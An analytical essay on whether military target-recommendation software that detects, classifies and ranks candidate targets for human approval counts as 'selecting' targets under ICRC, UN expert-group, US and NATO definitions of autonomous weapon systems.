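# Does a machine that nominates targets "select" them? Target recommendation and the definition of autonomous weapons

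## The question and the terms it turns on

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon system that can select and engage targets without further human intervention once a person has activated it. The United States, the International Committee of the Red Cross and most academic writers use some version of this definition. Armed forces have also adopted software that searches drone footage, satellite images and other intelligence for possible targets and recommends them to people, who decide whether to strike. It is not obvious whether such software "selects" targets. Most definitions of an autonomous weapon depend on what selecting a target involves, but Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study of the law of targeting, found no authoritative account of it.

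In a hypothetical case, an army is looking for mobile rocket launchers. Drones and satellites photograph several hundred square kilometres, and software compares every vehicle-sized object in the pictures with a target profile, a stored or learned description of what a launcher looks like. The software returns a list of eleven objects out of thousands, ranked by how well they fit the profile, with a location and score for each. An analyst reads the list and passes it to an officer, who approves the first entry. An aircraft crew receives the coordinates, flies there and bombs the object. Who selected the target?

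The officer has the obvious claim to have selected the target. No bomb would have fallen without the officer's approval, and the officer could have refused or chosen the fourth entry instead. But the officer chose among eleven objects, not thousands, and the belief that the first entry was a launcher came from the software. That belief matters because, as Sari points out, an attacker who knows that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives still doesn't know whether the thing a sensor has detected is a launcher or a lorry. Other people were also involved, at an earlier stage. The commander decided that the army would hunt launchers, and the engineers built the profile and set the minimum score for an object to stay on the list.

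Existing systems do parts of this work. Project Maven, a US programme, detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite imagery and passes the results to human analysts. Habsora, an Israeli system, reportedly cross-references several kinds of intelligence to suggest targets. Sari notes that such tools sometimes inform a decision that is still open, but may sometimes reduce the operator's role to confirming the machine's suggestion.

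### The vocabulary

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is one of two bodies that have done much to shape the terms. It is an independent humanitarian organization, neutral between warring parties, with a mandate to promote international humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war. It cannot make law, but its 2026 position paper, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, calls on states to adopt new binding rules.

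The UN expert group (the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons) is a forum for the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The group works by consensus and can recommend elements of an international instrument, but only the states can turn that instrument into law.

The ICRC introduced the idea of critical functions in 2014. These are the functions whose automation makes a weapon autonomous. They are selecting and attacking targets, and sometimes identifying targets is listed separately. Modern weapons also automate uncontroversial functions such as navigation, flight control and self-diagnosis, so a definition that included every weapon with any automation would be too broad to be useful.

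To attack or engage a target means to apply force to it. Sari reviewed the expert group's record and found that no participant had ever proposed a different meaning. Nearly all the difficulty is in defining "select".

The Harpy, an Israeli munition described in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), is plainly the kind of weapon the definition is meant to cover. Its operators can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It circles, compares the radar signals it picks up with a stored library of hostile air-defence systems, and dives on a match. People decided beforehand that hostile radars were fair targets, but nobody decided on the particular radar it hits. This is the ICRC's main concern: the user of an autonomous weapon "does not choose, or even know" the specific target. With the rocket launchers, by contrast, an officer settled on one object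 at one place before any force was used, even if the officer relied only on the software to identify it.

Software like that in the launcher case is a decision-support system, meaning any computer tool that informs human military decisions. A target-recommendation system is a decision-support system that proposes targets but does not itself apply force. It performs machine nomination, which means finding, classifying and ranking candidate targets and presenting them to a person. Soldiers already use "target nomination" more narrowly. In NATO's doctrine for planned strikes, it means proposing a target for the coming period of operations, after staff have researched the target and confirmed that it is lawful. Machine nomination also includes the earlier work of finding the target.

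Authorization is a person's approval of a strike on a particular target, however much thought went into it. An officer who approves a strike after an hour with the photographs has authorized it, and so has one who approves it after four seconds with the score, but it does not follow that both *selected* the target.

### Three readings of "select"

In ordinary English, to select is to pick something out in preference to something else. Sari breaks this down into a set of candidates, criteria for telling them apart, and a decision that prefers some to others. In the rocket launcher case, the software assembled the candidates. The criteria came partly from the people who wanted launchers found and partly from what the software had learned about how launchers look. The officer made the final decision. Two people can therefore agree on every fact of the case and still disagree about who selected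 the target, because they apply the word to different parts of the process.

On the broad reading, selection includes searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking targets. The ICRC used the word this way in its 2015 definition. On this reading, the software did most of the selecting and the officer finished it.

The successive-choices reading counts as selection every choice that advances some candidates over others, including ranking, but not the gathering of information. On this view, scanning the photographs was not selection, but the software selected when it cut the field to eleven and put one object first, and the officer selected later by giving approval. Gathering information and choosing can be hard to separate, because a single line of code may both score an object, which produces information, and drop it from the list because of that score, which is a choice. One could also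 argue that the engineer who set the cut-off made the choice and the software merely applied it.

On the final-decision reading, selecting a target means only deciding to engage that particular target. The officer made that decision, so the officer, not the software, selected the target. US policy comes closest to this usage, since it treats a weapon as not autonomous if an operator chooses the target.

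None of the three appears under these names in a treaty or directive, and official usage has shifted. The May 2025 version of the expert group's draft, known as the rolling text, dropped "identify" on the understanding that "select" already covered it, and the December 2025 version restored it as a separate function. The drafters presumably listed both verbs because they think the two mean different things, which is evidence against the broad reading, at least for the December version.

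The software is not the sole selector on any of the readings, even the broad one, because a person still made the last choice. The readings differ on whether the software's contribution also counts as selection.

### Performing selection and being an autonomous weapon

Even if the broad reading is correct and the software did select the targets, it does not follow that the army used an autonomous weapon. Whether the software performs the selection function is a separate question from whether the whole arrangement of software, people and aircraft is an autonomous weapon system, and treating the two as one causes a good deal of confusion.

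To meet the definition, an arrangement must be a weapon system that, once activated, both selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Recommendation software alone does not qualify, because it applies no force. Sari draws the boundary here too, since an autonomous weapon delivers force directly, whereas the outputs of a decision-support system reach the battlefield only through at least one layer of human decision.

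The software, the data link, the aircraft and the bomb can also be treated as a single system. There is some basis for this in the description that the expert group adopted in September 2026, which refers to weapons and technological components "operating together". EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) argues that those words could reach quite loose networks of sensors and analytical software. The enlarged system does engage targets, and on the broad reading most of its selecting is automated. It stays outside the definition because of the people involved, above all the officer who approves targets from the list before they are bombed. Whether it stays outside therefore depends largely on whether that approval is a real intervention. States in the expert group have worried that a system could be kept out of the definition on a technicality by a person who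 merely rubber-stamps the machine's proposals.

So even if the software selects targets, the arrangement is not necessarily an autonomous weapon. If neither the software nor any other machine in the chain selects targets, the arrangement is not an autonomous weapon, because a necessary condition is missing. But showing that the arrangement is not an autonomous weapon does not show that the software doesn't select targets, since the arrangement may fall outside the definition for another reason, such as the officer's intervention.

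All of this depends on the "and" in "select and engage". In 2019 the expert group agreed on looser wording, which listed autonomy in "the identification, selection or engagement of a target" among the essential characteristics of these weapons. Read literally, that "or" would make automated selection enough without automated engagement, so showing that a machine selects targets would go most of the way towards showing that it is an autonomous weapon. The 2026 text instead joins the functions with "and".

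According to an automatic United Nations transcript, the chair stated for the record shortly before the group adopted its text that the description depends on what a system can do, not on the purpose for which it was designed. If the army's network had a setting that sent the top entry straight to an armed drone with no officer involved, the officer's approval of one strike would show how the army used the network that day, but it would be weak evidence that the network could not act alone.

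### What depends on the answer

Some legal duties apply whether or not nominating a target counts as selecting it. Under Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. An officer who approves a launcher nominated by a machine still has this duty, and describing the software as only an aid does not excuse a careless approval.

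In the United States, the classification decides who has to sign off on a weapon. The Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), covers both autonomous systems and semi-autonomous ones, which are intended to engage only targets that an operator has selected. All weapons go through testing and review. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and deployment unless an exemption applies, according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). If the officer selected the launcher, the aircraft and its bomb are at most semi-autonomous and don't need this extra review. The case for review is much stronger if the software selected the launcher and the officer's approval counted for nothing.

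Whether a weapon counts as autonomous affects the procedure for fielding it. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written about the 2012 version of the directive, stresses that the policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The core of the policy did not change in 2023. Human Rights Watch (2023) adds that high-ranking officials can waive the review. Still, a programme office faces a shorter approval process if it can describe its product as recommending targets to an operator who selects them.

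The answer would determine which systems a new international instrument covers. The expert group's report contains prohibitions, a requirement of human judgment and control, and measures on risk and accountability. Its description of a lethal autonomous weapon determines which systems these provisions apply to. The ICRC (2026), commenting on the July draft, called that description the foundation for all the provisions after it and urged states not to reduce its scope. If software that nominates targets for human approval does not meet the description, an instrument based on these provisions would not regulate it, however many targets it nominated, unless it was part of a weapon that could act without that approval.

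No such instrument exists yet. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, but according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), diplomats at the November conference of the convention's 128 states parties could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban.

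## How software finds, classifies and ranks targets, and where this falls in the targeting process

Whether recommendation software selects targets depends partly on what it does before anyone sees a list. In an invented example, an army's software detects 10,000 objects in a contested district over one day, classifies 500 of them as military and puts 20 on a ranked list. Officers then approve 10 for attack.

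### From sensor data to a list

The software starts with data the army collects, such as drone video, satellite images, radar returns, intercepted radio signals and phone locations. It converts these data to a common format, with a time and place for each item. Typical errors are gaps and misalignments. If no sensor covered a valley, nothing in that valley can appear on the list of possible targets, and if two sensors' clocks are out of sync, one moving lorry can appear as two.

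Detection separates objects from background in the prepared data. For an image, the output is a set of outlines with coordinates. For video, the software may also link the outlines from frame to frame into a track. A detector can miss a vehicle under a net or outline a shadow. It can also count a vehicle twice if a building briefly hides it from the camera, so the 10,000 detections in the example probably represent fewer than 10,000 objects. The software has not yet classified any of them.

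Matching compares each detected object with the target profiles and outputs a label, such as "rocket launcher" or "lorry", usually with a score for the quality of the match. The typical error is a wrong label. An earlier edition of the U.S. *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* helps to explain why. It distinguishes a target's physical characteristics, which sensors can detect, from its functional ones, meaning what the target does within the enemy's forces. People can rarely observe function directly, so they have to infer it, sometimes with considerable speculation. A camera can show a pickup truck with six men in the back, but not whether they are fighters or farm workers.

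Even an accurate classifier can produce a poor list when most of the objects are civilian. Suppose that 400 of the 10,000 objects are military and the classifier recognizes 360 of them, but it also wrongly labels 140 of the 9,600 civilian objects as military, an error rate of about 1.5%. Together these make up the 500 "military" objects in the example. The classifier labelled 98.2% of all the objects correctly, yet 28% of those it labelled military are civilian. The 40 military objects it missed are harder to notice, because anyone who works only from the list will never see them.

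In cross-checking, the software looks for other evidence about a labelled object. If a radio intercept places a launcher crew at the same coordinates, the software may raise the object's score. If nothing supports the label, it may drop the object. The main danger is false corroboration. For example, three reports of a launcher may all come from one informant. An inference from two accurate sources can also be wrong, since a telephone's location does not show who is carrying it.

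Ranking can order the remaining records by confidence (how well the evidence supports the label) or by military importance (how much an attack would help the commander). The two are easy to confuse, typically by treating a confidence score as a priority. In US doctrine, a target's importance comes mainly from its relationship to other targets in the same system. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), for example, lists fuel stores, resupply vehicles and weather radars alongside launchers as parts of a ballistic missile force. An easily recognizable launcher with no fuel may matter less than the fuel store. A confidence score of 0.93 also doesn't necessarily mean a 93% chance that the label is right, unless someone has checked the scores against known cases.

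In the example, ranking also cuts the 500 objects to 20. If objects with higher scores are more likely to be labelled correctly, those 20 should contain a smaller share of mistakes than the 500. But if one model of civilian crane lorry fits the launcher profile very well, those lorries will rank at the top of the list.

In the last step, the software displays the ranked records to a person, perhaps as a map with a picture, a label and a score for each entry. The display may be out of date, for example if a launcher has driven off since the drone passed. It may also leave out important information, such as a report that contradicted a score, or the 480 objects that the software labelled military but left off the list.

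Project Maven does the early part of this work, using computer vision and deep learning, a way of training software on examples. Sari describes its output as annotations for analysts. That description does not include ranking objects or proposing attacks on them.

### Written and learned profiles

An engineer can write a target profile by hand, for example by specifying that a launcher is between nine and thirteen metres long, has at least six wheels and carries a rectangular block of tubes behind the cab. Anyone can read this rule and work out what will pass, including which vehicles it will misclassify. For example, a launcher under a false canvas top would fail, and a lorry carrying drainage pipes might pass.

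The Harpy's library of hostile radar signatures is also a preset profile, but radars are unusually easy to identify. A radar has to emit signals to work, so the signal the munition detects is also good evidence of the target's function. Pickup trucks and apartment buildings emit no comparable signal that would show what they are used for.

Alternatively, the software can learn the profile from data. People collect thousands of pictures and mark the ones that contain launchers. A training procedure then adjusts the software's internal numbers until its labels mostly match theirs. Nobody writes down what a launcher looks like, and the criterion can't simply be read off the numbers afterwards. If most of the launchers in the training pictures stood beside trees, the trees may have become part of the criterion, and the software may do badly in open desert. Testers can discover this only if they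 think to include desert scenes.

When software follows a written rule, it is reasonable to say that the engineer made the choice and the software merely applied it. If the target profile is learned from data instead, people choose the examples, the labels and the cut-off score, but nobody chooses the exact criterion that separates the objects the software flags from those it doesn't. This makes it harder to attribute the whole choice to the engineer, but it does not show that the software chooses in any richer sense than a sieve does. A single system can also use both methods, such as a learned classifier to label objects and a written rule to remove anything close to a hospital.

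### NATO's deliberate targeting cycle

Armed forces had elaborate procedures for choosing targets long before they had this software. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) sets out a six-phase cycle. Its fullest form is deliberate targeting, or planned action against targets that staff already know exist. The commander sets objectives, staff develop targets, and staff work out which weapons or other means could affect those targets. The commander then decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out their missions, and staff assess the results.

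Most of the narrowing happens in the stages below, which run from the first search to the moment before an attack.

| Stage | What people do | Nearest software step |
|---|---|---|
| Target discovery | Locate and identify objects of interest | Collection, detection and matching |
| Target development | Establish what the object is, where it is, what it does and why it matters | Matching and cross-checking do part of this |
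| Candidate target list | Hold developed entities that still await validation | None; the software's list usually comes earlier |
| Validation | Check the target against the commander's aims, the law, the rules of engagement and the quality of the sources | Cross-checking can help |
| Joint target list | Hold validated targets that the commander has not yet approved for attack | None |
| Nomination | Put validated targets forward for approval | None, despite the shared name |
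| Prioritization | Rank nominated targets by the commander's objectives | Ranking, if it measures importance |
| Approval | Issue the prioritized list as an order to engage | None |
| Positive identification | Confirm, before engagement, that the object is a valid military objective | Matching, repeated with fresh data |

An entry on the software's list rests on much less information and analysis than an entry on NATO's lists. NATO's five standards for even basic target development are identification, location, function, significance and description. An entry from launcher-hunting software gives a location, a proposed identification and perhaps a rough description. It is weaker on function, for the reason the Air Force gives, and may contain nothing about significance. NATO's analysts then have to complete the description, assess how the enemy's forces would cope without the target, and put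 the intelligence through quality control before the entity joins the candidate list. An object could therefore rank first on the software's list and still not qualify as a NATO candidate.

At validation, a board considers two questions that matching does not address, which are whether action against the target would serve the commander's objectives and whether it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement. The commander or a delegate chairs the board, with support from operations, intelligence and legal staff. NATO warns that calling something a "target" does not mean that forces may lawfully engage it. The same caution should apply when a classifier labels a vehicle "military", because that label can be correct for an army ambulance, which the law protects.

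In military doctrine, nomination normally comes after these steps, and the nominated targets are then ranked by priority. Software usually nominates much earlier, when an object has a label and a score but nobody has validated it. If an official says that a system "only nominates targets", a listener who knows the doctrine may wrongly assume that lawyers and intelligence staff have already examined them.

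Military usage is not entirely consistent, though. NATO also uses "nominated" for an entity that enters the process as a possible candidate. The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "target development nomination" for an entity that someone has identified as a potential target but that still needs development and validation, while the later target nomination list contains only validated targets. Machine nomination is closest to a target development nomination. These definitions may have changed since 2018. According to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026), the service's revised targeting doctrine incorporates updates from *Joint Publication 3-60*, including 50 revised definitions.

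In the invented pipeline, the 20 objects on the ranked list are nominations in the early sense. The officers may have sent all 20 through development and validation before approving 10, or they may have approved the 10 straight from the screen. The counts would be the same either way, so they show little about how much the officers chose.

Human planners also shorten lists. When a draft list contains more targets than the available forces can attack, US planners draw a cut line where they expect resources to run out. Joint Publication 3-60 treats the line as an estimate, so a target below it may still come under attack and one above it may not. Targets below the line stay on the draft, where a commander can ask about them. A software cut-off can be equally flexible if the display lets officers look below it. If it doesn't, anyone who relies on the list can't see the 480 objects below the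 cut-off.

Positive identification comes near the end of the deliberate cycle because the situation can change after a target is approved. NATO requires reasonable certainty about the target's function and location. Software can help by comparing a new image with the approved target's description. This task is narrower than the original search because people have already chosen the object and need to know whether they have found it.

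### The dynamic sequence

Mobile rocket launchers often don't stay in place long enough for the full targeting cycle. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear, or that staff locate, too late for deliberate planning. The U.S. Air Force cautions against equating deliberate targeting with fixed targets and dynamic targeting with mobile ones, because the distinction depends on whether there was time to include the target in a plan.

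NATO divides the work into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess. In the launcher case, they would go roughly as follows.

1. **Find.** A sensor detects a possible launcher, and staff decide whether it deserves further attention.
2. **Fix.** Staff direct sensors at the object to identify it and establish its exact position. They also estimate how long they have before it moves.
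3. **Track.** Sensors keep following the launcher, while staff watch for civilians nearby.
4. **Target.** Staff check the rules of engagement and the likely harm to civilians, choose a weapon and obtain final approval.
5. **Engage.** The aircraft attacks while staff monitor the situation around the launcher.
6. **Exploit.** Forces take advantage of any opportunity that the attack has created.
7. **Assess.** Staff examine the results and decide whether to recommend another attack.

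The US version has no separate "exploit" step, but it is more explicit about what each step must produce, which makes it easier to see where software fits. The find step ends with potential targets that have been "detected and nominated for further development", and validation comes only at the start of the target step. So in the dynamic sequence, US doctrine uses "nominate" for something that happens before validation.

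Much of what recommendation software does belongs to find, fix and track, steps that the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as depending heavily on intelligence and surveillance. The decision to engage falls within the target step. Selection happens there on the final-decision reading, but begins with the search on the broad reading. On the successive-choices reading, selection also includes some of the sorting in the find step, where staff discard some detections, pass others to deliberate targeting and send the urgent ones forward.

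When there is less time, the later steps depend more on the earlier ones. The same general standards apply to dynamic targets, but under Joint Publication 3-60 staff may describe them in less detail before an attack. An officer with ten minutes also has fewer chances to discover that a label is wrong than a planning team with several days. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons may be able to perform every step from finding the target to assessing the strike, with a much shorter approval process. Crewed and remotely operated aircraft can fit this description, so it does not by itself describe an autonomous weapon.

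### Selection as repeated filtering

Sari treats the targeting cycle as a series of filters that reduce a large pool of candidates to a few approved targets. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main decision-making body, applies the first, political filter by deciding which sets of targets may enter the process. Operational criteria then give priority to the targets that contribute most to the enemy's ability to fight, and staff later assess whether an attack is practicable. Intelligence criteria concern whether enough is known about a target. Legal criteria apply throughout, with a check that the target is a military objective before it joins the joint target list and an assessment of expected civilian harm before final approval. Dynamic targeting applies the criteria faster and less formally.

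On this account, target selection has many stages, and the commander's approval is only one of them. The invented pipeline also has several stages. It narrows 10,000 objects to 500, then to 20 and then to 10, and software applies two of the three filters. If each filter is part of selection, it is hard to explain why a filter would not count when a machine applies it.

Sari goes further and counts the sensory detection of objects as part of target selection. This is more open to dispute because detection seems to create the pool of candidates rather than narrow it, so it would not count as selection on the successive-choices reading. One reply is that detectors also exclude objects. If an engineer sets a detector to ignore anything under five metres long, most cars will never enter the pool.

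Military doctrine can also prove only so much about the definition of an autonomous weapon. NATO describes joint targeting as a process of "selecting and prioritising targets". This fits Sari's account of selection as an extended process, although naming the two activities separately could suggest that ranking is not selecting. Elsewhere NATO uses "target selection standards" to mean technical requirements on detection, such as the permitted error in a target's location and the minimum size of an object. NATO wrote these documents to organize the work of a headquarters, so states drafting a rule about weapons could reasonably give "select" a narrower meaning.

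Sari finds automated tools at every stage of targeting, from discovery to execution, but each handles particular tasks, and no existing system runs the whole process. Discovery suits machine learning because it involves comparing large amounts of data. Software also matches profiles and reportedly helps to set priorities. Quality control is harder to automate because deciding whether to believe a source usually takes judgment about context, which programmers cannot easily reduce to rules. Software can still support validation by comparing sources, as Israel's Habsora reportedly does. Sari thinks a deployed weapon is even less able to run the full process, because it would need computing power close to that of an intelligence centre and live access to the wider intelligence network.

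This finding rests on public descriptions and press reports, so it doesn't rule out a classified system that does more. The limits on computing power may also not last. And the finding covers only individual systems, while an army could buy tools for detection, cross-checking and ranking from three suppliers and connect them. None of the three would run the whole process, but together they could reduce 10,000 objects to a list of 20 without anyone examining any of the objects before the list was produced.

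## The ICRC definition, in which selecting includes searching and identifying

For several years the ICRC explained "select" with a list of activities, starting with searching for a target. That list is the main support for the broad reading. The ICRC has since dropped the list and now defines autonomous weapons by what triggers the use of force.

### The wording from 2014 to 2018

In March 2014 the ICRC brought together representatives of 21 states and 13 independent experts to discuss autonomous weapons. There was no internationally agreed definition, so the ICRC (2014) supplied one for the meeting. It covered weapons that can independently "select and attack" targets, which the ICRC spelled out as autonomy in acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking them. In the phrase "select and attack", selecting covers everything before the attack, but in the longer list it is a single step after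 acquiring and tracking.

A year later the ICRC wrote the wider meaning into its definition. Its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS)* (2015), a statement to a meeting of states in Geneva, used "select" to mean "search for or detect, identify, track" a target. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), the report of its second expert meeting, held in March 2016, added the word "select" itself to the explanation, which became "search for or detect, identify, track, select".

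Sari found that the ICRC kept this approach in its 2017 and 2018 submissions, though not always consistently. Even in April 2015, the ICRC's closing statement, made four days after its opening statement at the same meeting, listed "identifying, selecting, and attacking targets" as if identifying were a separate function.

Ending the 2016 explanation of "select" with the word "select" makes it circular, but it also adds a choice, which the 2015 list lacked. Under that list, a system that found, identified and tracked every vehicle in a district would have "selected" them all, even if it preferred none of them. The ICRC did not explain what the second "select" meant. It can't mean the same as the first, because the word would then be defined by itself. The most natural interpretation is the narrower sense from the 2014 list, picking out a target after finding and tracking it. The broad reading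 therefore relies on a formula that uses "select" in a narrower sense.

### Machine nomination, word by word

The software that finds rocket launchers clearly meets the first words of the 2016 definition, because it searches for targets and detects them. People decided where the drones would fly, but nobody looked through the pictures for launchers.

Whether the software "identifies" targets is less clear. It assigns objects to a class, such as launchers, which is less than positive identification in NATO's sense. Assigning a class is probably enough under the ICRC definition, because the ICRC wanted the definition to cover existing weapons, many of which only match signals against a stored description.

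The software can track an object through a video but not in a single satellite picture.

The software also did part of the second "select" if that word covers narrowing down the possible targets, but the officer did all of it if the word means only choosing an object to attack.

A machine that nominates targets therefore performs most of the activities on the list. On the broad reading, it selects targets, even though a person completes the selection. But the definition doesn't specify how many of the activities a machine must perform to count as selecting.

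If any one of these functions is enough, the formula is too broad, because a search radar would "select" every airliner it detects. If all of them are necessary, the formula is too narrow. The launcher software would select targets when it worked from video but not from satellite pictures, and a landmine, which the ICRC counts as an autonomous weapon, would select nothing because it cannot track.

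It makes more sense to read the list as a description of a process that people and machines can share. Selecting is then a matter of degree, and in the launcher case the software did most of it. A speaker at the 2016 meeting argued that armed forces risk delegating the decision to kill when they hand over too many of the tasks in the targeting process, so it isn't enough to look only at selecting and attacking. This is a good argument for paying attention to machine nomination, but a weaker one about the meaning of "select", since the speaker treated the other tasks as important *in addition to* selection.

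States disagreed about the formula. According to Sari, Switzerland adopted it word for word, while the United Kingdom distinguished detecting a target from selecting one. In 2018 the United Kingdom accepted, for example, that the Phalanx, a ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles, can detect a target using parameters set by its controller, but denied that it can both detect and select one by its own reasoning. It also regarded automated detection as unproblematic, though automated selection might not be. On that view, much of what the launcher software does would not count as selection. The problem is that if "select" requires a machine to reason for itself, then a gun that picks out a particular missile and fires at it without human approval does not select its target either.

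### Why the definition does not cover every sensor

Under the ICRC's definition, an autonomous weapon must attack targets as well as select them, and it must do both without human intervention. A broad meaning of "select" therefore does not by itself make the definition very broad. A search radar applies no force, so it does not attack targets. If the radar guides a missile battery whose crew decides on every launch, the radar and battery together do apply force, but only after people intervene.

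The launcher arrangement falls outside the definition for the same reason. The ICRC could define "select" broadly because the rest of the sentence limited which weapons the definition covered.

Some participants in the 2016 meeting still found the definition too broad, especially as a basis for regulation, because it included existing weapons that states consider lawful. The ICRC replied that it was using the definition to compare all the weapons that raise the same core questions, not to establish a prohibition. Those questions were whether a weapon's attacks can comply with the law, who is responsible if they don't, and whether using the weapon is ethically acceptable. One participant agreed that a broad definition was useful at the start, because studying existing weapons could show what makes their use lawful.

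*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) repeats the objection, pointing out that the usual definition, based on selecting and engaging, covers mundane weapons that have existed for decades as well as futuristic ones. Someone who supports strict rules because they imagine a robot hunting people through a city may not realize that the same rules would apply to a gun that has defended ships since 1980.

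The ICRC now wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons, so it can no longer answer critics by saying that it isn't proposing any prohibitions. Its *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, from March 2024, gives a better answer. It proposes a broad definition for the whole treaty but bans only autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons would face restrictions, for example on where and for how long they operate. An old missile-defence gun could therefore meet the definition without being illegal. Critics could still object to the restrictions, but they would have to argue about each one on its merits.

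This criticism does little to weaken the broad reading of "select". A missile-defence gun picks the particular missile it fires at, so the definition would cover it even if "select" meant only that last step. The definition is broad mainly because it includes every weapon that can act without a person, however simple.

### From a list of activities to a trigger

The ICRC's 2021 formal position no longer relied on the list of activities, and its 2024 submission restates the approach. A person activates the weapon, and its sensors then measure things such as heat, movement, shape or radio signals. When the measurements fit a generalized target profile, such as the radar signature of a type of military vehicle, the weapon applies force. "Without human intervention" means that the match, rather than a person's decision about that particular target, triggers the strike.

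The ICRC used the same definition in its October 2025 position paper and kept it in the March 2026 version, which added an executive summary and editorial changes.

Neither version explains "select", but the ICRC uses the word in ways that suggest a narrower meaning than before. It refers to a sensor "detecting the information required to select a target", which treats detection as a step before selection rather than part of it. Elsewhere it describes an object that triggers a weapon "to select it for a strike". It also gives "locking on" to a pre-defined target as an example of a function other than selection. Under the 2016 formula, if a crew chose a ship and a missile then searched for and tracked it, the missile would have done much of the selecting. The ICRC's remarks are consistent with one another, but none is a definition, and it may not have chosen the word carefully each time.

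The reference to activation also matters for machine nomination. A person activates the Harpy before it finds a target, whereas in the launcher case the software finds the target before the officer decides. No target remains for a machine to select once the aircraft takes off.

One could reply that the army activated the whole network, including the aircraft, when it switched on the software that morning, so the search came after activation. But the officer's approval then also came after activation, which makes it a human intervention between activation and the use of force. The arrangement is outside the definition on either account.

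In its 2024 submission, however, the ICRC proposed that human inputs should not count as interventions if they "do not materially affect" the weapon's autonomous selection or engagement. If the aircraft would bomb the first entry on the list whatever the officer pressed, the officer's click would clearly not count. The ICRC's wording is less clear about an officer who could stop the strike but approves every entry without looking at it.

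### What the user knows

Because a match with the profile triggers the strike, the user of an autonomous weapon usually doesn't know the specific target in advance, or exactly when and where the weapon will strike. According to the ICRC, users therefore have to judge, before they activate the weapon, whether every strike it could make while and where it operates would be lawful. The ICRC contrasts autonomous weapons with weapons whose user "chooses to apply force to a specific target at a specific time and location".

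This contrast gives a fairly clear result when an officer authorizes each strike. The officer in the launcher case knows that the aircraft will attack the object at the top of the list, and knows where that object is and roughly when the bomb will fall.

If the object turns out to be a crane lorry, the officer misidentified it but still knew which object the aircraft would bomb. The ICRC's test concerns whether the user knows *which* object the weapon will strike, and a user can know that while knowing almost nothing else about the object. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that the officer's decision was careful or lawful.

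It also matters little whether the officer approves targets one at a time, because an officer who approves all eleven entries at once still knows which eleven objects the army will attack. But if the officer instead approves strikes on "anything that scores above 0.9 in the next two hours", the officer doesn't know which vehicles will meet that condition or where they will be, and a match with the profile will trigger each strike. That approval activates an autonomous weapon, provided that the software can send the aircraft or drone to attack without further human approval.

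When a weapon triggers its own attack, the user usually doesn't know the specific target, but sometimes does. Suppose an army is certain that an island has only one radar and sends a Harpy to circle over it. The crew knows what the munition will hit, even though a match with its stored library will still trigger the attack. The ICRC presents the user's ignorance as a result of how autonomous weapons function, and says only that users "likely" will not know the target. In a case like the Harpy's, what triggers the attack is a better guide to whether the weapon meets the definition than what the user knows.

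The officer's knowledge of the target shows that the strike was not autonomous. But that knowledge came from the software's list, and it doesn't settle whether making the list was part of selecting the target. The old formula implies that it was. The newer test emphasizes the officer's choice of a specific target, so it fits the final-decision reading better, but the ICRC has not said that selection consists only of this choice.

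### Decision support is outside the paper's scope

The ICRC says in its current position paper that decision-support systems are "outside the scope of this paper". This exclusion doesn't settle whether such tools select targets. The ICRC also leaves accountability and the ethical concerns about autonomous weapons out of the paper, and it doesn't deny that these weapons raise ethical concerns.

A simpler explanation is that the ICRC deals with these tools elsewhere. Footnote 13, attached to the sentence about decision support, refers readers to the ICRC's separate 2025 submission to the UN Secretary-General on artificial intelligence in the military domain. In 2024 the ICRC published a report on the subject with the Geneva Academy, a research institute. As Sari notes, the report defined decision-support systems as tools that "assist humans at different levels in the chain of command" with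 decision-making tasks. This definition describes the tools' purpose but not which functions they perform, so a tool could assist an officer's decision by doing some of the selecting.

Although the ICRC's definition excludes these tools, its position paper lists the rapid integration of AI into targeting among the trends that could erode existing limits on autonomous weapons.

The ICRC's 2024 submission contains stronger evidence against the broad reading. The ICRC wrote there that autonomy in functions "other than the selection of, and application of force to, targets" does not by itself make a weapon system autonomous, and its examples were navigation, intelligence collection and decision support. Taken literally, this means decision support is not selection. The statement is also hard to reconcile with the 2016 formula, because a large part of military intelligence work is searching for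 and identifying targets.

Still, this was one sentence about broad categories. Decision support includes tools for planning supply routes as well as tools for finding launchers, and the ICRC may not have been thinking of software that ranks targets. It also changed the sentence in its October 2025 paper, which gives navigation and "locking on" as its examples and mentions decision support only in the separate statement about scope. Anyone citing the ICRC for the view that machine nomination isn't selection therefore has to rely on the 2024 sentence.

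The wider trend in the ICRC's usage does count against the broad reading. In September 2025 it proposed that the UN text list identifying and selecting as separate functions, which Sari describes as a reversal of its earlier position. The broad reading therefore fairly describes what the ICRC meant by "select" between 2015 and 2018, but it is doubtful that the ICRC still uses the word that way.

The ICRC uses the term "decision support" for tools *designed* to aid human decisions, but it defines an autonomous weapon by what triggers the use of force. Advisory software that an army connected directly to an armed drone would therefore still fall under the definition.

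### Which functions are critical

Hayir, in *Defining Weapon Systems with Autonomy* (2022), makes a different criticism, that the ICRC's wording is vague and never explains what makes a function critical. The paper proposes a test based on international humanitarian law. Under this test, a function is critical if giving a machine autonomy in it creates a substantial likelihood of breaking that law, because of the part the function plays between the weapon and its target.

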